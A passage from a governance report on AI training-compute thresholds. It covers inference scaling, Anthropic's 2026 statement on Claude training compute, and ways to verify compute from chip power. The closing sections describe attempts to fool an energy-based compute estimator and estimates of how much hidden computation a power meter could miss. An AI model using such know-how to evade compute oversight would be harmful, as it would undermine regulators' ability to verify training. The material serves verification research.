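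For a model in continuous training, a developer would have to tie each compute declaration to a date and a checkpoint. The declaration could give the total compute used to produce that checkpoint, identify the earlier checkpoint from which training continued, and list the compute added since. A verifier could then check each addition separately and see whether two releases shared earlier training. Without that history, two honest developers could report very different totals for the same model, depending on where each began counting.

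## Computation spent after release: models that reason for longer

Further training adds to a model's training compute, but inference does not, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. The model's performance, however, depends partly on how much inference the user allows for each task, so two people using the same model, with the same declared training compute, can get quite different results.

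### Ways to spend more on a task

The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it try an approach, notice an error and start again. It can also attempt the task many times, after which a program, a person or another model picks the best attempt. Several copies of the model can also work as a team of agents, dividing up a job and checking each other's results.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, drew wide attention to longer reasoning. The launch chart, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), had two panels showing scores on the same difficult mathematics test. The first showed scores rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, which is part of training. The second showed scores rising as the finished model used more compute on each question, which is not training.

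GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, shows how widely a single model's scores can now vary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting and 99.9% at best. Any training compute figure for Astra would be the same in all these cases.

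The effort setting doesn't reliably indicate total inference, though. With the standard software, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort. The whole test cost $49,791 with no reasoning but only $26,098 at maximum effort, presumably because a model that thinks longer before each move wastes fewer moves.

Models also solve more tasks when they get several attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. If every task had an 88% chance of success on each attempt, Astra would have solved 99.98% within four, so there must be a few tasks that it fails nearly every time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% within four attempts, fewer than Astra solved in one.

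### Scores at different budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, it received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was right or, for the medical tasks, what it scored. It received no such feedback in the other five. When the text grew too long, a summary replaced the older part.

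| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget | Increase | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 |
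| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets grew so little. In AISI's summary *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, extra inference did seem to be useless. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the sample had only 12 problems. The gain of 11.7 points there amounts to between one and two more problems solved, and it varied widely among the models.

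The scoring also favours large budgets. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback and later submitted a worse answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Their main curves therefore show what a user could get from a model if a person or program could recognise the right answer.

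Hacking tasks meet that condition, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. On 71 short exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI found that success on such tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of points, and each further point takes more tokens than the last.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a small fixed budget increasingly understate what models can do.

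### Trading training compute for inference

If more compute at inference can improve a model's answers, a developer can train the model with less compute and let users use more on each task. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated this tradeoff in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. For most language tasks, they expected that a developer could cut training compute tenfold without losing performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer. For problems that break down into steps, they expected a hundredfold cut in training compute to require 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute.

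Extra inference saved the most training compute on tasks where a computer can easily check answers and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing code that must pass automatic tests. On these tasks, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics.

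In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested these estimates on newer models. Leading models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

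Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. The gap in operations is probably even smaller, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so need fewer operations per token. The comparison is also rough, because it averages the best ten models in each group, which come from different companies and dates.

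A cleaner comparison uses two open models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Therefore, no single exchange rate can convert inference compute into equivalent training compute for all tasks.

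### When serving overtakes training

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations once, while each token that the finished model reads or writes takes about 2 × N. After T tokens, inference has used 2 × N × T operations, which equals the training compute when

T = 3 × D

The size of the model, N, cancels out, so the point at which inference overtakes pre-training depends only on the number of training tokens, D. That point is 44 trillion served tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 47 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B and 71 trillion for Beam. If ten million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, DeepSeek-V3 would reach it in about six weeks. Reinforcement learning raises the number of tokens needed, to 6 × D if it took as many operations as pre-training. Attention over long texts reduces the number, and reusing stored results for text the model has already read increases it.

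Epoch AI expects inference over a model's lifetime to use more compute than training, often much more. A company that plans to serve many users therefore has a reason to train a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute. One published formula relating performance to model size and data implies that using 16 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed for each answer to a fifth with no loss of quality. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models are getting smaller relative to the training-optimal size, with the ratio halving about every 15 months. These smaller models have used a lot of training compute for their ability, while models that rely on long reasoning have used little for theirs.

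### Ord's case against relying on training thresholds

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens any rule that uses training compute to identify dangerous models. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference would therefore match a roughly 100- to 10,000-fold increase in pre-training, and the thousandfold gain in his example is near the middle of that range on a log scale.

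He expects the trouble to begin with a few important tasks, because nobody needs to pay for 10,000 times more inference on every task. He also concedes that current methods often plateau, that models above the threshold benefit from inference too, and that the most capable models will probably still have large training runs. For these reasons, he would adjust the thresholds rather than abandon them.

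In Ruiloba Portilla's data, returns to inference diminish in every period, and models with more training compute score higher at any given inference budget. At his exchange rate between inference and training compute, three 14-fold steps multiply to less than 3,000-fold more inference, compared with Ord's 10,000-fold. He and Ord differ mainly over whether a small model can keep improving across that range, and Ruiloba Portilla thinks it would usually stall first.

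That reply is convincing for exam-style questions, which supply much of his evidence. It is less convincing for hacking, where AISI's tests found models still improving at the largest token budgets. In a simulated attack on a company network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The choice of model also mattered. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Extra inference improved good models but did not bring weak ones up to their level, though a better model was not necessarily trained with more compute.

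For a single task, prices don't support a second reply to Ord, that heavy inference is expensive and therefore easy to notice. If a model normally uses 10,000 tokens on a problem, 10,000 times as much is 100 million, the size of AISI's largest network tests. One such run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5.

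The computation would be equally hard to spot. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A single H100 could do this in around five hours at pre-training speeds, or about six days at the very low utilisation seen when models generate text for reinforcement learning. Ord adds that inference doesn't need one large data centre, so watching the biggest sites would miss it. A company that sells access to a closed model can see how much each customer uses, but nobody can track use this way when an open model runs on someone else's chips.

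Cost matters more when a task is repeated many times. A million runs at $85 each would cost $85 million, and if each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in reply to Ord that the price of reaching a given level of ability drops quickly. Ruiloba Portilla puts the median fall at 73-fold a year for one set of tests, although other ways of averaging his data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

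### What a law could count

A law could add inference to the total, but it would have to specify whose inference counts. Counting everything a model has ever processed would mostly measure how heavily it is used. A simple chatbot with 5 billion active parameters that served a trillion tokens a day would use 10^22 FLOP a day and pass 10^25 in under three years, without becoming any more capable. No one could calculate the total for an open model, because anyone can download it and run it privately.

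Counting by user fits better with having cloud providers identify their large customers. But an office of 50,000 people who each use 2,000 tokens has the same total as one person who uses 100 million tokens to attack a network. The attacker could also spread the work across several accounts or providers.

Counting compute per task would come closest to measuring what worries Ord, but it would need a much lower threshold. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their code, has some of the largest published budgets for a single task. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one run took 19 days and cost $2,600, and Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt. A model with 37 billion active parameters would use 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP on that many tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Users could stay under a per-task limit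 by saving the work and resuming it as a new task, and the work of a team of agents has no obvious boundary between tasks.

A developer also could not estimate any of these three counts in advance, as it can with training compute. Erben and colleagues exclude inference after release from the thresholds because it happens downstream of the developers the thresholds address. They acknowledge that a combined count could be useful in some contexts.

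Ord suggests keeping the present threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose developers have trained them to use heavy inference. He admits that this would blur a clear line, and the lower threshold might by now cover most serious models. He also suggests classifying models by tests that assume a large inference budget. The EU could do this through its power to designate models by capability, but California would have to change its law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers of the most advanced ones to consider inference when they assess risk.

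Testing at several budgets looks more workable than counting inference. The developer does the work before release, and a regulator can see from the curve whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. The testing can be expensive, since the most important tasks often need the most tokens. The test would also have to specify the software around the model, which changed Astra's score far more than most differences in effort did.

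### Chips that both train and serve

Inference after release also makes the declared training figure harder to check because, as Ord notes, the chips that trained a model can start serving it once training ends. A verifier who knows how many chips a company has, and for how long, can calculate only the most compute it could have used for training. Erben and colleagues make the same point about estimates of a customer's capacity based on cloud providers' records.

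Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training. Together they could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company says it used a quarter of the chip time for training, or 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rest to serve customers. If it had used 35% for training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but the number of chips would be the same.

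Sales records would be of limited help. Suppose they show 20 trillion served tokens on a model with 50 billion active parameters. Serving those tokens would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what the chips could have done in the remaining three-quarters of the time. The gap might equally come from hidden training or from the normal inefficiency of generating text one token at a time. To tell the two apart, the verifier would need to know how fast those chips serve that model and how much of the time they were idle for lack of demand.

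The purpose of a computation can change after it has run. A company might answer customers' questions in March and train a new model on the saved answers in June. Chip records from March would correctly list the work as serving customers, although it also produced training data.

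## Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 operations

The companies with the strongest models rarely publish parameter counts, token counts or GPU-hours, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations that worked for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic gave a partial figure for its Claude models on 4 December 2026. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

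Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, posted the same claim on social media that day. According to backslashN, he then clarified that the figure includes post-training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, says Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

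Anthropic has some reason to prefer a low figure. California law does not count a model trained with under 10^26 operations as a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it. A low figure also makes the company look efficient. But Anthropic is asking for a threshold that would bring more Claude models under the law, which implies that some of them took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

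### Which models, and counted how

Anthropic has not said which models used under 10^26 operations. Because developers release small models alongside large ones, "most" could be true even if the largest models exceeded the threshold. For example, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 form a series from smaller to larger. If Fable 5.2 had used 5 × 10^26 operations, the other three could still be under the threshold.

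Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guesses that the models below 10^26 include most of the Opus 4 series and possibly Opus 5.0. Anthropic counts as a frontier developer in California if it has trained even one model above that threshold. The word "most" suggests, but doesn't confirm, that it has.

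Anthropic has also not said whether its total covers rejected rollouts or private synthetic data, though including post-training settles the largest question about what to count. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, paraphrases Kaplan as contrasting the compute in a single training run with the compute used for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Taken literally, that would exclude both synthetic data and reinforcement learning from the total. Excluding reinforcement learning contradicts McCandlish's reported clarification, so the paraphrase may be loose.

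Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would move a model over the threshold only if it was already close. A teacher model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10^25 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens. Adding that would take a model from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 operations, but a model that used 3 × 10^25 would reach only 4 × 10^25.

Earlier training could matter more. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pre-training. If so, the European and Californian rules would both include Fable 5's original training run in Fable 5.2's total. A company that counted only the further training could report a much smaller number, even if it counted the operations in that training accurately.

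### The estimates that now look too high

Kaplan did not name the estimates he had in mind. Nesov's own is one candidate. He had put the initial pre-training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the announcement he changed several assumptions at once:

| Assumption | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
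| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of the training cluster, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |

The architecture method reproduces both totals. With the earlier values, the model would have trained on 78 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13, or 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. With the revised values, it would have trained on 27 trillion tokens, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware estimate falls by nearly the same factor, since half as many chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations.

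The table includes the assumption about serving efficiency because Nesov inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic could afford to charge. If chips serve a model inefficiently, each token costs more, so a given price and profit margin imply a smaller model. Any of the assumptions in the table could have been wrong, and the announcement doesn't show which. Nesov also chose the new values to fit the announcement, so his revised total doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's claim.

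Epoch AI's best-documented Claude estimates do not conflict with the statement. They are 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. Epoch AI inferred both from benchmark scores and describes them as low-precision. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate can be roughly checked against a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU, $20 million to $50 million would buy 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts Epoch AI's estimate at the top of the range.

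Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, explains how uncertain such figures are. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it can, because a hardware estimate needs an assumption about utilisation. It gives three levels of confidence, each with a 90% range:

- The range is threefold either way if the developer has published specific technical details.
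- It is tenfold if the inputs come from something like a detailed leak.
- It is 31-fold if the estimate rests on, for example, models with similar capabilities.

An estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations in the last category would have a range of about 10^25 to 9 × 10^27. That range is too wide to determine whether a model was above or below the American threshold, and a fourfold error would be normal.

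Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Our World in Data noted that about half of the notable models in the database had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates were for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

A company's spending on chips gives only a very loose upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that had gone on chips at $2 per chip-hour, the chips could have performed 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the speed used above, enough for 72 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of that capacity presumably served customers or ran experiments, but the spending total doesn't show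 how much.

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When nobody outside a company knows a model's size or training data, an analyst can still test the model and infer its compute from the result. The method combines two relationships. The first is a scaling law, a curve fitted to many training runs that shows how prediction error, or loss, falls as compute rises. The usual form is

L = E + k / C^a

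where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and k and a are numbers fitted to the data. The second relationship links loss to benchmark scores.

Researchers normally use these relationships to predict scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this for AI agents. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability. To estimate a closed model's compute, an analyst works backwards from score to loss, then from loss to compute.

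The reverse calculation assumes that the new model's developer got as much capability from each operation as the developers of the models used to fit the curve. That assumption fails if the new model's developer had better algorithms or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability one year later, and about a thirty-sixth after two years.

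Suppose an analyst in 2026 uses a curve from 2024, on which a closed model's score corresponds to 10^27 FLOP. If the sixfold rate held, the developer needed only 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The uncorrected estimate would be 36 times too high and would place the model above the American threshold of 10^26 when its training compute was actually below it.

Dividing by 36 isn't a reliable correction, because the yearly rate is uncertain. In this example, a threefold rate would give 1.1 × 10^26, just above the American threshold, and a tenfold rate would give 10^25, the European threshold. The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves little compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as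 efficient. An analyst who measured progress on small models would then underestimate it for large ones.

Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's scores without lowering its pre-training loss. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pre-training loss of about 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. An analyst would wrongly infer from those scores that pre-training had grown, when the gain came from elsewhere.

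The size of this error can differ between companies at the same date. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that this acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic sped up similarly only in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If that is right, a single curve for all developers would have been wrong for at least one of the two companies between those dates.

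### Whether compute still identifies the strongest models

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broader criticism that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Newer, smaller models often beat older, larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed the older Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters and about a fifth of the training compute. The gap in compute was narrower because Meta trained its model on far more text.

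Erben and colleagues concede much of this but argue that other measures meet regulators' needs less well. They would use compute only to identify the most advanced models, so they need it to rank models roughly correctly, not to have a fixed relationship with ability.

Anthropic's disclosure strengthens Hooker's case because, by the company's account, some frontier models in 2026 fell below a threshold that California and New York chose to identify frontier models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

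The disclosure is a problem for Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26, because the change would have removed most of the year's Claude models from the presumption of systemic risk. Their plan to select the top 10 to 20 models by compute might miss some of them too. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If that projection was close, a list of the 20 largest training runs could leave out every Claude model under 10^26.

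The strength of this evidence depends on which models Anthropic meant. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on Anthropic's index, against 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If Opus 5.5 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and GPT-6.2 Astra used at least as many as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra, then compute is a poor way to rank current models. If only the older Opus models were below the threshold, the evidence for that conclusion is weaker.

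Erben and colleagues' position also has some support. Anthropic wants to lower the threshold rather than abolish it, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover models that 10^26 misses, but it would quickly become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, developers could match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations after about 15 months.

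backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to develop dangerous capabilities. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute those capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

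### The records that would settle the figure

A verifier would need to know what Anthropic counted and have the records to recount it. The European Commission is in the best position to ask for these, because the AI Act lets it request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, training time and training compute.

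| Record | What it would establish | Who can demand it now |
|---|---|---|
| The compute total for each 2026 model, with the counting rule | Which models "most" refers to | The Commission |
| Active parameters and training tokens for each stage | An architecture estimate | The Commission |
| Tokens generated for rollouts and synthetic data, including discarded ones | The compute that 6 × N × D misses | The Commission, if relevant to compliance |
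| The checkpoint from which each model started | Whether the total includes earlier training | The Commission, if relevant to compliance |
| Job logs from the training clusters | A hardware estimate, and any work left out | The Commission, if relevant to compliance |
| Cloud providers' own workload records | A check on logs that Anthropic controls | Unclear |

The European Commission may already have training compute totals for some of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic had to notify the Commission of any 2026 Claude model on the European market that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the guidelines call for a total to two significant figures. That total would follow the Commission's counting rule, so it might differ from the figure Anthropic used for its public statement. The Commission publishes the names of models with systemic risk, but the AI Act does not require it to publish their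 compute.

Neither California nor New York has a routine right to the number. California's attorney general could presumably seek records in an investigation, but would first need reason to suspect that a model exceeded the threshold.

Anthropic could also let an independent evaluator check the figure. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes data on how it divides its compute, that it plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has already drawn on confidential evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.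 An evaluator could similarly confirm that a named model's training compute, counted by a stated rule, was under 10^26 operations without revealing the model's size or training data.

### Whether loss would be easier to verify

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set shared limits using pre-training loss instead. To calculate loss, a program gives the model some text and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If every probability were one half, the loss would be 0.69, and the perplexity, which expresses the same result on another scale, would be 2.

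One large advantage of loss over training compute is that a verifier can remeasure loss from the saved parameters. Measuring loss on 100 million tokens for a model with 450 billion active parameters takes about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or eight hours on eight H100s at the speeds used above.

The verifier would need a text that the model had not already learned from and the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, because later training changes the parameters. Every company would also have to use the same text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that they currently don't. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI measured its model on OpenAI's own code, so these numbers don't show which model predicts text better.

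Kaplan's main objection on this point is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model that emerges from reinforcement learning. For example, it could change how training slows down at the end of the run, or train partly towards a different objective. Customers don't pay for low pre-training loss, so the developer would have no commercial reason to avoid this. A verifier could then measure the loss correctly and still underestimate the model. A developer could also move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement.

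Even honestly reported losses can rank models incorrectly by capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index (149 against 137). A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capabilities.

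Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model. A developer could lower its score on those tests only by making its product worse or by cheating, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the cheating. A regulator could repeat both measurements by running the model, but could not use either to determine whether the developer had crossed a legal threshold still set in operations.

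## Measuring and classifying a chip's work from its power and current

A chip uses electricity for every operation it performs, so a verifier who doesn't trust a developer's records could measure the chips' electricity use instead. In 2026, some researchers estimated the number of operations from the energy the chips used, while others tried to tell training from inference by how power or current changed from moment to moment.

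### From energy to a FLOP estimate

In the most direct attempt to count operations, a researcher trained small language models on two NVIDIA V100 chips, an older type that developers once used for leading models. The estimating software could read the machine's power and activity sensors but not the training code. Its formula was, in essence,

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead) / energy per operation

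The energy above idle is the energy the chips used during the run minus what they would have used doing nothing. Some of it goes into moving data to and from memory and between the chips, and some is overhead that any job has, whatever its size. The rest should be the energy used for arithmetic. To find the energy per operation, the researcher ran calibration workloads while another program counted their operations, then fitted the formula to the results.

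Suppose the two chips draw 500 watts above idle for 1,000 seconds, using 500,000 joules. If overhead takes 50,000 joules, data movement is negligible and calibration gives 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the estimate is 450,000 / (5 × 10^-12), or 9 × 10^16 FLOP.

The researcher ran each of 88 configurations ten times. The configurations differed in the model's size and shape, the length of the texts and the number of texts per step, and all kept both chips at least 80% busy on average. The researcher calibrated the formula on a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, then repeated the calibration and test with 200 different splits.

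The median error was 15.1% with power, memory activity and traffic between the chips as inputs, and 12.9% with power alone. The extra signals didn't help, probably because every workload kept the chips busy with similar arithmetic. A small neural network that used all three signals and the running time reduced the error to 10.4%.

That median error would be well within the European Commission's 30% margin, but a median doesn't show how large the biggest errors are. The three-signal formula was off by more than 20% for many configurations, even after the researcher took the middle estimate from repeated tests. The error therefore seems to depend on the model's design. A real training run has one main design, so measuring it for longer wouldn't average out the error.

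The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a single-board computer, where the average error across 21 workloads was 4.5%. The two experiments used different number formats and summarised errors differently, but the estimates clearly didn't improve on the larger hardware.

The researcher then tried to mislead the estimator without using more than twice the normal chip time. Under the most effective strategy, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. That worst error would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP look like 9.4 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. The neural network was the most accurate version on ordinary workloads but the easiest to mislead. In another test, the monitoring software recorded one training run as four separate ones, which would matter for any threshold that applies to a single run.

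One person designed both the estimator and the attacks on it. A real opponent might know less about the software but would have far more time and money to defeat the estimator.

### How much hidden work an energy reading allows

The formula's main weakness is that the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an NVIDIA A100, a chip from the generation between the V100 and the H100. With 16-bit numbers, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values being multiplied, since some values make more transistors switch. Across all number formats, the energy varied 25-fold, from a minimum of 0.79 picojoules with 8-bit numbers to a maximum of 19.5 with 32-bit numbers.

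A gigawatt-hour of electricity could therefore correspond to between 1.6 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers. If the verifier didn't know the number format, the range would be 1.8 × 10^23 to 4.6 × 10^24. The researchers couldn't control the chip's voltage on their machine, but based on the physics, they expect it to also change the energy per operation, by a factor of about 1.5.

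The V100 estimates were much closer than this because the researcher calibrated them on ordinary training in one number format. Kimpson and colleagues asked a harder question: how much undeclared work could a chip have done without its energy use contradicting the declaration? A verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work actually needed less, the difference could have powered something else. This gives an upper limit:

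hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per operation + uncertainty about overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work uses 30% of an A100's capacity. For each operation the chip could have performed, the uncertainty about the declared work's energy is 0.3 × 1.09, or 0.33 picojoules, and the uncertainty about overhead adds 0.13, for a total of 0.46. The researchers estimate that a hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules, so the uncertainty could conceal hidden work equal to 0.46 / 0.51, or 90%, of the chip's capacity.

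The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Together, the two limits allow hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. Real schedules may not reach this upper limit, but tests on an A100 showed that at least 0.41 is achievable. An energy meter combined with a check on the declared number format could therefore miss hidden work equal to about two-fifths of the chip's capacity.

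The limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can re-run the declared work to measure its energy and also knows the chip's clock speed. The verifier has no method ready for use that can establish the clock speed without trusting the operator, and if the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 1. The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two transformer computations the researchers measured, and that the chip was never cold during the period. A limit of 0.059 would be useful for verification, but it depends on all of these conditions.

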